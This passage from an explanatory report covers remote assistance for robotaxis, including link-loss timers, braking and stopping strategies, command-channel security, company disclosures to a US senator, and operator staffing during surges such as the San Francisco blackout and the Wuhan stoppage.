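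A slow connection is a more serious concern when an answer can quickly go out of date or when the vehicle is moving. If the connection fails completely, even a stopped car may be left blocking a lane with no one to help it leave.

### The timer that declares the link lost

The agent needs a definite time limit for waiting for the operator. Suppose the operations centre sends the vehicle ten heartbeats a second. Each valid heartbeat restarts an on-board timer, and if the timer reaches a set length T, the agent declares the link lost. With T at 0.5 seconds, the agent does this after about five missing heartbeats. The companies do not give their values for T in their letters, and German law lets the manufacturer choose the value.

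T has to be longer than the ordinary variation in network delay. Half a second may be too short, given May Mobility's figures. If one heartbeat takes 100 ms to arrive and the next, sent 100 ms later, takes the worst-case 500 ms, they arrive 500 ms apart. A 0.5-second timer would run out just as the second arrived, although the link was still working.

To choose T, engineers can record the gaps between heartbeats on the roads the vehicle will use and count how many exceed each possible value of T. They can then weigh the harm from unnecessary stops against the harm from reacting late to a real loss. The table compares these harms over 1,000 hours of operation, using invented numbers. It assumes 20 real losses and 1 unit of harm for each unnecessary stop. Each second of delay in reacting to a real loss causes 50 units of harm if a remote driver was steering and 1 unit if the ADS is still driving.

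| Timer | Distance covered at 50 km/h | Unnecessary stops | Total harm, remote driving | Total harm, ADS driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 4.2 m | 2,000 | 2,300 | 2,006 |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 300 | 800 | 310 |
| 1 s | 13.9 m | 40 | 1,040 | 60 |
| 2 s | 27.8 m | 10 | 2,010 | 50 |

The best timer here is 0.5 seconds for remote driving and 2 seconds when the ADS is driving, so a vehicle that allows both should change its timer with its mode. It can also respond in stages, for example by easing off the accelerator after 0.2 seconds, which does little harm if the link returns, and beginning a minimal risk manoeuvre after 0.5 seconds.

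Brettin and colleagues point out that if a system's latency limit is 250 ms and the network hovers around that value, the vehicle may switch rapidly in and out of its permitted conditions. One remedy is to set a stricter limit for returning, such as requiring latency to stay below 200 ms for ten seconds.

Heartbeats from the centre test only the link to the vehicle. The operator's commands may still reach the vehicle after its video has stopped reaching the operator. Each heartbeat should therefore include the number of the latest video frame on the operator's screen, so that the agent can detect a frozen picture. After a gap, the network may deliver a burst of delayed heartbeats, so the agent should check their time stamps before treating the link as restored.

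### Braking when nobody is driving

The simplest response to a lost link is to brake in a straight line. For a speed v, a timer T and a deceleration a, the vehicle stops after

d = vT + v² / (2a).

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with a 0.5-second timer, moderate braking at 3 m/s² gives

6.9 + 32.2 ≈ 39 metres,

and hard braking at 8 m/s² gives

6.9 + 12.1 ≈ 19 metres.

Stopping in a shorter distance protects whatever is in front of the vehicle but endangers whoever is behind it. For example, a car may be following one second behind at the same speed, with a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the vehicle ahead brakes at 3 m/s², the following car stops in time. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the following car hits it at about 41 km/h.

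*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) simulates a vehicle losing its connection and braking to a standstill while another vehicle follows it. The simulations start from about 186,000 scenes taken from drone recordings of a straight city street. They use two models of the following driver and several reaction times. The table gives the share of scenes that ended in a collision, with each range covering the two models.

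| Reaction time of the driver behind | Leading vehicle brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Leading vehicle brakes at 1.71 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

The researchers stress that these percentages are not crash rates for real roads. Many scenes are consecutive moments from the same pair of vehicles, and the simulation does not include how often a link fails or how often someone is following closely. It also assumes that the following driver never brakes harder than 3.41 m/s² and that the cars have no automatic emergency braking. Both assumptions probably make the percentages too high. In a separate run with both vehicles braking at 6.5 m/s² and a one-second reaction time, about 10% of scenes still ended in a collision.

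The simulation is better evidence for comparing the two columns. Gentler braking gives the driver behind more time, which is especially useful because that driver sees no red light or pedestrian to explain the stop. But at 1.71 m/s² a vehicle needs about 63 metres to stop from 50 km/h, including the half-second timer. If it cannot steer itself, it may leave its lane or hit something in that distance. Neither braking rate is safe everywhere, so the vehicle needs to detect what is ahead and behind before it chooses one.

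### Making the vehicle less dependent on the link

Using several mobile networks at once makes a complete loss of connection less likely. If each of two networks is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 9 seconds a day. But a tunnel or a power cut can disable both. If such shared causes account for a fifth of each network's downtime, the vehicle has no connection for about 3 minutes a day. Heartbeats use so little data that the agent can send them over both networks and ignore the duplicates.

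Another remedy is to slow down as the link gets worse. German law does this for remote driving by tying the permitted speed to latency. The agent could also tie it to the space available for stopping. To stop within a distance D, the vehicle's speed must not exceed

v = √(a²T² + 2aD) − aT.

With 20 metres free and braking at 3 m/s², the maximum speed for stopping in time is about 34 km/h with a 0.5-second timer and 23 km/h with a 2-second timer. Limiting speed this way helps when a connection fades gradually. If the connection fails suddenly, it helps only if the vehicle was already driving within the limit.

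Planning routes by network coverage avoids some stretches of road with a poor connection. Brettin and colleagues' review of earlier work describes a planner by Neumeier and Facchi that sends remotely driven vehicles only along roads with sufficient network performance. It also describes a procedure by Hans and colleagues for adding a new district to a service. The procedure predicts how often the connection will fail, because collecting enough real failures to prove the rate would take too long. The service operator then keeps monitoring the district, since a network that was good at first may later become overloaded.

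Researchers in Munich proposed keeping a "free corridor" ahead of the vehicle. The operator's screen shows the path the vehicle would follow if the link failed, and the operator must drive so that it stays clear. At 50 km/h, with the timer and moderate braking used above, the corridor must be 39 metres long. Brettin, Braun and colleagues object that a long corridor may be impossible to keep clear around parked cars or road works, while a short one forces the vehicle to brake hard. A pedestrian can also step into the corridor after the connection has failed, and the corridor does not protect the car behind.

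The most capable remedy is for the ADS to drive on and pull over by itself. Waymo's letter says that its vehicles can continue to a suitable place if they lose contact with remote staff, and Zoox describes a similar ability. Motional's vehicles stop in a safe position, moving to one if necessary. Tesla's letter does not explain what happens if the link fails while an operator is steering, but the 10 mph cap limits the consequences. At that speed, a vehicle with a 0.5-second timer and moderate braking stops within 6 metres.

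### Allowing remote help only where the vehicle can stop alone

The senator's report notes that these assurances assume the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without guidance. Brettin and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption, asking why a vehicle inside its ODD would need help at all. Outside its ODD, the ADS may be unable to stop safely if the link fails. Better communication equipment on the vehicle cannot remove this risk, because the vehicle's manufacturer does not control the radio masts or how many other people use them.

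They propose giving remote operation its own ODD. A person could drive or assist the vehicle only in conditions where it can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without a connection, using either the ADS or a separate system. As the vehicle approaches the limit of these conditions, it must hand control back to an ADS that can continue, or stop while it still can. If it crosses the limit, whether unnoticed or on purpose, nobody can predict what it will do when the link fails. They suggest that crossing it deliberately might be justified in an emergency, for example to rescue a passenger from immediate danger.

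On a highway with a limit of 80 km/h, for example, the ADS might be able to drive in dry weather but not in rain. A remote operator could take over when it rains, provided that the vehicle can still stop safely by itself in the rain. If neither the ADS nor remote operation can handle snow, the authorities might allow the service in summer and refuse it in winter.

The main benefit is that safety no longer depends on a connection that nobody can guarantee. A lost connection may interrupt the trip, but the vehicle can still stop safely. Brettin and colleagues accept that this rules out using remote operators in situations the ADS cannot handle, a common argument for having them. They also concede that the stopping system would itself be a Level 4 system. A manufacturer therefore could not avoid building one by employing remote drivers.

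The proposal's choice between "inside" and "outside" the ODD is too strict for many requests. A vehicle that cannot tell whether an object is a plastic bag may still be able to stop in front of it. Such a vehicle already meets the proposed condition, which requires only that the vehicle can stop. The proposal would mainly restrict cases where the operator leads the vehicle into a scene that it perceives poorly, such as a work site with people walking between machines.

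A vehicle can also lose the ability to stop safely partway through a manoeuvre, for example while it is in the oncoming lane to pass a parked van. The agent should therefore not start a manoeuvre unless the vehicle could finish or go back without the operator. Each approved manoeuvre should include a plan for finishing or going back, so that the vehicle does not have to work one out after the link fails.

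According to Brettin and colleagues, *BSI Flex 1886*, the 2023 British guide to remote operation, calls for vehicles to have enough self-driving ability on board to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when the link degrades or fails, even if people normally drive them remotely. The guide describes stopping in a straight line as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios" and says the problem needs further research.

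ISO 23793-1, the 2024 standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, conflicts with the proposal on one point. The standard states that the manoeuvre "is not performed by a dedicated system" but is a function within the ADS. Brettin and colleagues want to allow a dedicated system, because engineers could design it for places where the ADS cannot drive. It would only have to stop the vehicle, which is simpler than completing the trip. It might also keep working after the ADS had crashed.

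The disagreement is partly about terminology, because a stopping system that perceives the road and plans a path could count as part of the ADS, which would satisfy the standard. In practice, it matters how much the two systems share. If both rely on the same camera, mud on its lens could disable both, even if one is called "dedicated". A separate system also needs a clear rule for when it takes control, or the two could send the brakes conflicting commands. The standard does not cover remote operation, so it does not specify what a vehicle should do when an operator has led it beyond the limits of its ADS.

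### When stopping is the hazard

A vehicle can stop without a collision and still cause harm. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, argue that engineers have concentrated on the risk of a crash and paid too little attention to what a stationary vehicle obstructs. They collected incidents from news reports, hearings and city records:

- In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked traffic.
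- During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several vehicles pulled over but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.
- In Austin in 2026 a robotaxi stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance until first responders steered it out of the way by hand.

San Francisco's transport agency also reported that autonomous vehicles repeatedly stopped in front of buses and streetcars, and Waymo vehicles blocked streets there during the later power cut.

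The collection shows that such stops happen, but not how often, because it includes only reported cases. Four of its eleven entries concern a different problem, vehicles that moved when they should not have, including the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian. The paper does not establish how many of the stops followed a lost connection. A shared network failure could make ten vehicles stop together, but so could a software fault.

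Tandon and colleagues want vehicles to stop where they keep lanes and ramps clear and leave a path for emergency vehicles. While the link still works, the agent can keep an up-to-date list of nearby stopping places that excludes fire station exits and tram tracks. If the connection fails, the vehicle can then drive to the nearest suitable place it can reach safely.

They also propose that vehicles recognise police officers and firefighters, understand their gestures and spoken instructions, and accept more guidance from remote operators. Remote guidance could have helped in some of these incidents, but it is unavailable when the link is down, as is the voice device that California requires for connecting emergency responders to a remote operator. For a vehicle without a connection, the useful proposals are those that let someone beside it tell it to move. First responders could steer the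 robotaxi in Austin by hand, but a vehicle without a steering wheel would need another form of local control. That control would have to reject orders from anyone impersonating a police officer.

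## Protecting the command channel from attack

A vehicle that takes orders over a mobile network has to reject commands from impostors. The command channel is the path between the remote operator and the on-board agent, including the servers in between. Most of the checks described so far guard against mistakes and accidental faults, but an attacker can attack at the worst moment and make a false message look normal.

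### What an attacker could gain

An attacker who could send false instructions could tell a stopped vehicle that a closed lane is open. The acceptance check could miss a false message about a signal, just as it could miss the mistaken answer about the school bus in Austin.

False reports from the vehicle can do as much harm, because they lead an authorised operator to give the wrong instruction. Zhang, Mao and Feng (2026), in *Hardening the CAV Ecosystem to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks*, describe how falsified data could enter the stream between vehicle and operator. Authenticating the operator's instruction does not make it safer if false data has hidden a pedestrian from the operator.

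An attacker could also block the channel and leave vehicles without help. In tests for *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (2025), researchers interfered with a Tesla's mobile connection and cut the car off from services such as software updates, remote unlocking and location tracking. They did not run full road tests, so the result does not show how a robotaxi would react.

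Stolen video and location data threaten privacy even if the attacker never moves a vehicle. *Connected and Exposed* (2025) describes a 2022 case in which security researchers reached several manufacturers' internal systems through poorly secured interfaces and retrieved location histories and personal data from thousands of vehicles. A company can limit such losses by restricting what its operators see. Motional's staff, for example, have no access to cabin cameras or audio.

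The control centre is the most valuable target because it can reach the whole fleet, whereas a key stolen from one vehicle should give access only to that vehicle. The attacker may also be an employee. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the United Nations' rules on vehicle cybersecurity, puts abuse of privileges by staff first in its list of threats.

### Proving who sent an instruction

TLS is the standard protocol for secure connections. On the web, usually only the website proves its identity, but in mutual TLS the vehicle and the server both do. Each presents a certificate, which ties a public key to a name, and proves that it holds the matching private key. They also agree on temporary keys, which they use to encrypt each message and detect any change to it.

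Mutual TLS identifies the machines but not the operator, so companies add multi-factor login. It also protects a message only as far as the server where the connection ends, so if that server forwards instructions, an intruder on it could alter them. To prevent this, the operator's workstation can sign each instruction with a key held in a separate security device, and the vehicle can check that signature too.

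An attacker might also record a genuine instruction and send it again later. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because the attacker does not need to read the message. The signature should therefore cover the vehicle's identity, the request number, the message number and the expiry time. Suppose vehicle 17 receives message 41, which expires at 10:00:07. It rejects a copy that arrives at 10:00:05 because it has already used message 41, and it rejects a copy that arrives at 10:05 because the message has expired. Vehicle 23 rejects any copy because the message names vehicle 17.

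The expiry test needs a clock that an outsider cannot set back. UNECE lists satellite navigation signals among the messages attackers might fake, so the agent should measure expiry with an on-board counter that only moves forward. The UNECE regulation also requires controls on how vehicles store their keys, and gives as an example hardware security modules, which are chips designed to use a key without revealing it. Because a robotaxi may stay in service for years, the agent must be able to replace an encryption algorithm that has become weak.

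Zhang, Mao and Feng consider that encrypting commands takes little computing and adds little delay, but that encrypting video could require much more computing and add more delay. They instead put a small encrypted mark in each video frame, containing data such as a sequence number, the time and the vehicle's position, and tested this on a real drive. The mark can expose an old or substituted frame and also measures the delay, but it does not hide the picture from an eavesdropper. The data they list do not include a fingerprint of the image, so a valid mark would not prove that the rest of the frame is unaltered. Their argument against encrypting video is also weak for a robotaxi, because four compressed camera streams total about 4 megabytes per second, and processors with built-in encryption functions can handle many times that. Tesla and Waymo both told Senator Markey that they encrypt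 everything they send between vehicles and remote staff.

### Limiting the damage from a stolen account

Some attacks will get past the login, so the vehicle should limit what any account can do. If remote assistance, software updates and fleet-wide orders each required a different key, someone who stole an assistance key could not use it to install software. Permissions should also differ by role, as they already do at Waymo.

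The vehicle's own software should enforce the limits on each instruction, such as speed caps, so that an intruder at the control centre cannot switch them off. Tesla's operators can also lock and unlock doors and reboot systems, according to Tesla's letter. Requiring a vehicle to be stationary before it accepts a reboot command would protect passengers from both intruders and careless employees.

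The agent can reduce the exposure further by accepting assistance only in reply to its own open requests. An intruder could then mislead vehicles that were asking for help, but could not send a path to the whole fleet.

Fleet-wide orders need a different limit, on how many vehicles they can reach per minute. If a company with 3,000 vehicles sets this limit at 1%, or 30 vehicles, and staff notice a false order after five minutes, the order has reached 150 vehicles instead of 3,000. The limit matters even for stop orders, because thousands of vehicles stopping at once could block a city's streets, even if each one stopped safely.

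A single vehicle cannot enforce this limit because it has no record of the orders sent to others. A separate system with its own signing key can enforce it if vehicles refuse any fleet-wide order without that system's signature. The limit also has to allow for emergencies. California gives companies two minutes to direct their fleets away from an area, but at a limit of 30 vehicles a minute, directing 300 vehicles would take ten minutes. A second person at another site, with a separate key, could approve a faster release.

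### When someone jams the link

Encryption does not help against jamming. The agent often cannot distinguish jamming from the signal loss in a tunnel, so it should treat both as a lost connection and bring the vehicle to a safe stop without remote help. An attacker may choose where the link fails, and if the vehicle always brakes in its lane, the attacker also chooses where it stops. A vehicle that can drive on to a suitable place avoids this problem.

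A second mobile network helps if the attacker disrupts only one, but a nearby jammer may affect both. The agent should never switch to an unprotected connection because the protected one has failed. When the link returns, the vehicle and the centre should authenticate each other again, and the agent should discard any instructions from before the interruption. If twenty vehicles lose contact on the same few streets, the centre can stop sending others there while someone investigates.

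### Why Aurora has less to lose

Aurora's main defence is to leave out remote steering, braking and acceleration, so, Interiano told the senator, "neither Aurora's team members nor external actors can remote control a vehicle" on the road. This is a strong argument, because an attacker who steals a password still has no remote driving function to use. Tesla allows direct control at up to 10 mph, a speed at which a car can still seriously injure a pedestrian, so it has to protect both that function and the software that enforces the cap.

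Aurora's trucks still accept information and advice, some of which they may be unable to check. They also pull over if nobody answers a request, so someone who blocked the channel could strand trucks on the hard shoulder. An attacker who could install altered software through an update might add the missing function, so the argument also depends on how well Aurora protects its updates.

*Managing Cybersecurity for Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, illustrates how much exposure remains without remote steering. It analyses a hypothetical driverless truck that receives waypoints from a remote operator but does all the driving itself. It identifies more than 90 threat scenarios, with attack paths through both the control centre and the truck, and proposes 24 countermeasures covering secure communications, access controls, better-protected workstations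 and ways to keep the command channel working. The number of scenarios does not measure the danger, since one likely and severe scenario could matter more than all the others.

*On The Road To Security Risk Management in Vehicle Teleoperation Scenarios* (Ndifuna, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, examines only three network threats, including interception and replay, that arise when a remote station connects to a vehicle, receives its data and controls it. The thesis excludes the remote station and the vehicle, so it does not assess the risk of a dishonest operator or a compromised control centre.

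### What the companies disclosed and withheld

The senator asked each company to summarise how it protects the link. The table gives the main points of their 2026 replies.

| Company | What it disclosed |
|---|---|
| Aurora | No remote steering, braking or acceleration; security based on government and industry guidance |
| May Mobility | Mutual TLS certificates; refusal of expired and unauthorised commands; continuous monitoring for threats; no raw streamed data kept after a session |
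| Motional | Encryption; a segmented network; the fewest rights each role needs; separation of duties |
| Nuro | Strong authentication, encryption, redundancy and access controls, without details |
| Tesla | A hardware-based login for every remote connection; encrypted and authenticated channels; a security framework certified to ISO 21434 |
| Waymo | Mutually authenticated encryption; a hardware-backed login; company-managed devices; rights tied to certification |
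| Zoox | A private, isolated wireless network; encryption; a multi-factor login for approved people |

May Mobility's reply is the most useful for judging the on-board agent because it names a protocol and a kind of command the system rejects. None of the seven letters describes a limit on fleet-wide orders, how quickly the company could cancel a stolen key, or the results of a test attack.

Aurora called parts of its security architecture proprietary, and Nuro said that publishing details could create vulnerabilities. Nuro's concern is a fair reason to withhold network layouts or unfixed flaws, but a weaker reason to withhold the general design, since a sound design should stay secure as long as its keys are secret. Independent audits could reassure the public without revealing details. Waymo says its 2025 audit of remote assistance included cybersecurity, but the findings in its letter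 cover only training, procedures and industry best practice.

### The dispute over staff abroad

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas. About half of its remote staff work in two cities in the Philippines. In a letter to the company, Markey (2026) warned that hostile actors might physically seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". He also argued that staff abroad may be subject to foreign laws instead of American cybersecurity and data-protection rules. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey later called the practice an unnecessary risk.

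In its reply, Waymo stressed that remote staff do not drive its vehicles. They work on company devices in buildings with restricted access and may not bring personal electronics onto the operations floor. Only staff in the United States handle collisions and other complex emergencies. Waymo also argued that its four sites make the operation harder to attack, because work moves to another site if one fails.

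Waymo's reply is convincing about driving, since an intruder in the Philippines would have no remote steering. The intruder could answer only the requests assigned to that centre, which would involve about 35 vehicles at a time if half of the roughly 70 people on duty are abroad. But at 10 seconds per answer, 35 accounts could send up to 2,100 false answers in ten minutes if enough requests came in. Waymo could reduce this risk by having two people in different countries answer questions that the vehicle cannot check, such as whether a school bus has its signals on.

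The reply is weaker on foreign law and privacy. Encryption protects video on its way to the operator, but the operator has to see it, and a foreign government might compel an employee or contractor to hand over what they can access. Waymo's letter does not address this risk. Having four sites protects against an outage but gives an intruder more places to try. Moving all staff to the United States would remove the foreign-law problem, but not the risk of a dishonest employee or a stolen account.

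### What the rules require

Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval in countries that apply it. In the European Union it has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and existing types since July 2024, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle type's life, and must renew the certificate at least every three years. The manufacturer must assess the vehicle's connections to outside systems, monitor vehicles in use and report to the authority at least once a year. It must also manage risks from contracted service providers, which would probably include a firm that supplies remote operators.

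The regulation's annex lists threats and the measures a manufacturer must consider. These matter most for the command channel:

| Threat | Required measure |
|---|---|
| Fake or replayed messages | The vehicle verifies that messages are authentic and unaltered |
| Interception | Protection of confidential data sent to or from the vehicle |
| Flooding or blocking of communication | Measures to detect the attack and recover |
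| Manipulation of remote-operation functions | Security controls on systems with remote access |
| Abuse by staff | Controls on back-end systems |
| Failure of a critical server | Recovery measures |

The regulation sets these goals without numerical limits, and it does not require mutual TLS, set a maximum age for a command or restrict fleet-wide orders. Approval authorities test only a sample of the manufacturer's measures, so security depends heavily on how thorough the manufacturer's risk assessment was.

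ISO/SAE 21434, the industry standard that the Volpe Center used, provides a method for that assessment. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) applies it in six steps. For the command channel, an engineer might:

1. identify the damage, such as a vehicle entering a closed lane and hitting a worker
2. identify the threat, a false instruction that the lane is open
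3. trace a path to it, such as a stolen operator account
4. rate how feasible that path is
5. rate the impact, here severe
6. combine the two ratings into a risk value, which determines whether the design needs more protection.

One method rates an attack as more feasible the farther away the attacker can be, so attacks on a channel that uses a mobile network rate high. The result also depends on which attackers the engineer considers. Zhang, Mao and Feng consider attackers ranging from lone hackers to hostile states, as well as insiders. An engineer who leaves out hostile states could dismiss the senator's scenario of a seized centre without examining it.

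*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) warns that a threat analysis of the vehicle as a whole may overlook ways in because it assumes attackers cannot directly reach internal parts. The modem and the remote operation modules need their own analysis, repeated when their software changes.

The United States has no equivalent approval requirement. NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) draws on ISO/SAE 21434 but is only guidance. A draft UN regulation on automated driving systems will count as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of its notification. That process began after the United Nations (2026) received the text on 28 July. The regulation will not address this gap for remote staff, because GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN working group lists remote assistance and connectivity among the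 subjects left out of the first version.

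## Serving many vehicles that ask at once

Even a secure, well-connected operations centre can fail if too many vehicles need help within a few minutes. Companies plan remote staffing around ordinary demand, when cars' problems are usually unrelated. A power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once, and each may remain stopped in the road until an operator is free.

### The San Francisco blackout

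On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its vehicles to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. But a vehicle sometimes asked a remote operator to confirm that it could proceed, and waited for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the late answers added to the congestion.

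Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services:

- From noon some signals were out, but the cars had no notable trouble with them.
- At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to the depot because some of its own facilities had lost power.
- At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual number. Answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited.
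- At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of two minutes or more when a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. Some cars stopped more than once, so accounts that use this total to report more than 1,500 stalled cars are incorrect. The total also includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so dividing it by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate.

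Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative declined to give the number when the commission asked for it on 9 January, citing trade secrets. Waymo disclosed it in a filing three weeks later.

Waymo says it set up the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. This is plausible, because a rule that gives a few operators some extra work in a small fleet can overwhelm the whole staff in a large one. But Waymo controlled the size of its fleet and could have recalculated the workload as it added cars.

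The company has since changed the software so that it can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces their requests. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, went further, saying that cars at dark lights in a regionwide outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert, so staff can react sooner than they did in December.

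### Delayed ambulances and unanswered calls

A committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the blackout on 2 March 2026. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), three or more of the company's cars got in the way of emergency crews. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and Waymo cars also held up firefighters heading to two fires, including the one at the substation.

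The city also had trouble reaching the company. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* says the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive five times in three hours, naming places where stationary robotaxis were blocking traffic.

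Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had delayed its responses to hotline calls as well as to vehicles. A few people assigned only to the hotline could probably have handled the evening's 31 calls. From July 2026, California law requires that first responders be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

Waymo apologised and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers. It declined to say how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood questioned the use of operators in the Philippines, and Jain replied that their location had made no difference. Jain is probably right, since the cars were waiting for a free operator, not for the network.

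### Wuhan and the Fourth of July

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said at least 100 vehicles had stopped (Reuters, 2026). Some stopped on elevated roads, where passengers sat for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026).

A passenger interviewed in Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) called customer service repeatedly and got no answer. After about half an hour, a recorded voice in the car mentioned a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a breakdown between the vehicles and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*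 (2026), also attributes the stoppage to a lost cloud connection, which made the cars stop where they were. Baidu had still not published a cause when the service partly returned to Wuhan's outskirts in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

If that diagnosis is right, the Wuhan stoppage had a different cause from the one in San Francisco. Waymo's cars in San Francisco could reach the centre, but too few people were free to respond. Extra operators would not have helped in Wuhan, because they could not have sent the cars anything until the connection returned. In both cities, cars were left in traffic because they depended on an answer that did not come. A draft Chinese national standard completed in June requires an ADS to control the vehicle sensibly by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La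 Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* that China also suspended new robotaxi authorisations a few weeks after the Wuhan stoppage and lifted the suspension in July.

Waymo's cars jammed San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, without a blackout. More than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks show, and shuttle buses could not get through, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Some cars ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Neither outlet mentions a backlog of requests, so the cause may have been crowds and traffic alone. Still, the December fix covers only dark signals, and other events can also stop many cars in one place.

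### Staffing for an ordinary hour

In February 2026 Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles and 70 remote staff on duty, or one person for every 43 vehicles. It does not publish how often its vehicles ask for help. Suppose that each sends one request an hour and that each request takes an operator one minute. The number of operators at work is then, on average,

3,000 requests per hour × 1/60 hour = 50.

The other 20 are a reserve, because requests do not arrive evenly. If the requests are random and independent, the workload varies around an average of 50 with a standard deviation of about √50, or 7. Seventy is almost three standard deviations above the average, so demand will seldom reach it.

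The Erlang C formula, which comes from the study of telephone exchanges, gives the chance that a request finds everyone busy. It assumes random arrivals and handling times that vary around their average. For a workload of *a* operators and a staff of *c*, the chance is

C = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + X),

where X = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a).

With a = 50 and c = 70, C is about 0.005, so about one request in 200 has to wait. The average wait for those requests is 1/(c − a) = 1/20 of a minute, or 3 seconds.

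If demand rises by 30%, so that a = 65, 70 operators can still keep up, but about 44% of requests have to wait, for an average of 12 seconds each. If demand rises by more than 40%, requests arrive faster than the operators can answer them, and the queue keeps growing. Fleet growth has the same effect. At one request per vehicle per hour, a fleet of 4,500 vehicles would need 75 operators working constantly, five more than are available.

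### When 800 cars share a problem

Suppose a blackout hits one city, and 800 cars there then each need an answer after every five minutes of driving. All 70 operators serve these cars, and each answer still takes a minute.

1. If no car had to wait, each would send a request every 6 minutes, five for driving and one for the answer. That makes 800 / 6 ≈ 133 requests a minute, which would need 133 operators. All 70 are therefore busy all the time.
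2. Together they answer 70 requests a minute.
3. With 800 cars sharing those answers, each car gets one every 800 / 70 ≈ 11.4 minutes.
4. The car spends 6 of those minutes driving or getting its answer, so it waits for the other 5.4.
5. Every minute 70 cars join the queue, and each stays for 5.4 minutes, so about 70 × 5.4 ≈ 380 cars are waiting at any moment.

Another 70 cars are stopped while an operator deals with them, and only 350 are driving. If all 800 cars start out driving, more than 300 are waiting for an operator within ten minutes.

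The blackout also affects the other 2,200 vehicles, which still send about 37 requests a minute. If operators answer those first, they can answer only 33 a minute from cars in the blackout, and the same calculation gives a wait of 18 minutes with 600 cars in the queue.

An annual average hides the surge in requests during a blackout. If 3,000 vehicles each send one request an hour, they send about 26 million a year. An hour of blackout adds about 8,000 requests even if every car gets an immediate answer, which raises the yearly total by 0.03%. A planner who looked only at the average would see no reason to hire more staff. The Erlang formula doesn't account for the surge either, because it assumes that requests are independent, while a blackout makes many cars ask at once. With independent requests, some cars solve their problems as others ask for help, which partly offsets the new demand.

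This example does not reconstruct what happened in San Francisco. Waymo says its exchanges usually last seconds, and if each answer in the example took 20 seconds, 50 operators could handle all the requests. The result depends heavily on how long answers take and how often cars ask, and Waymo keeps both figures confidential.

Hiring for the worst hour would mean almost doubling the staff in this example. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, wants the government to ensure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Cummings and Koopman also want extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Reserve operators would help if they could start within minutes, since the queue in the example has almost fully formed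 after ten. Making the cars ask less often works immediately. If they needed an answer only after every 15 minutes of driving, the workload would fall to 800 / 16 = 50 operators, the same as in an ordinary hour.

### Acting alone and sharing answers

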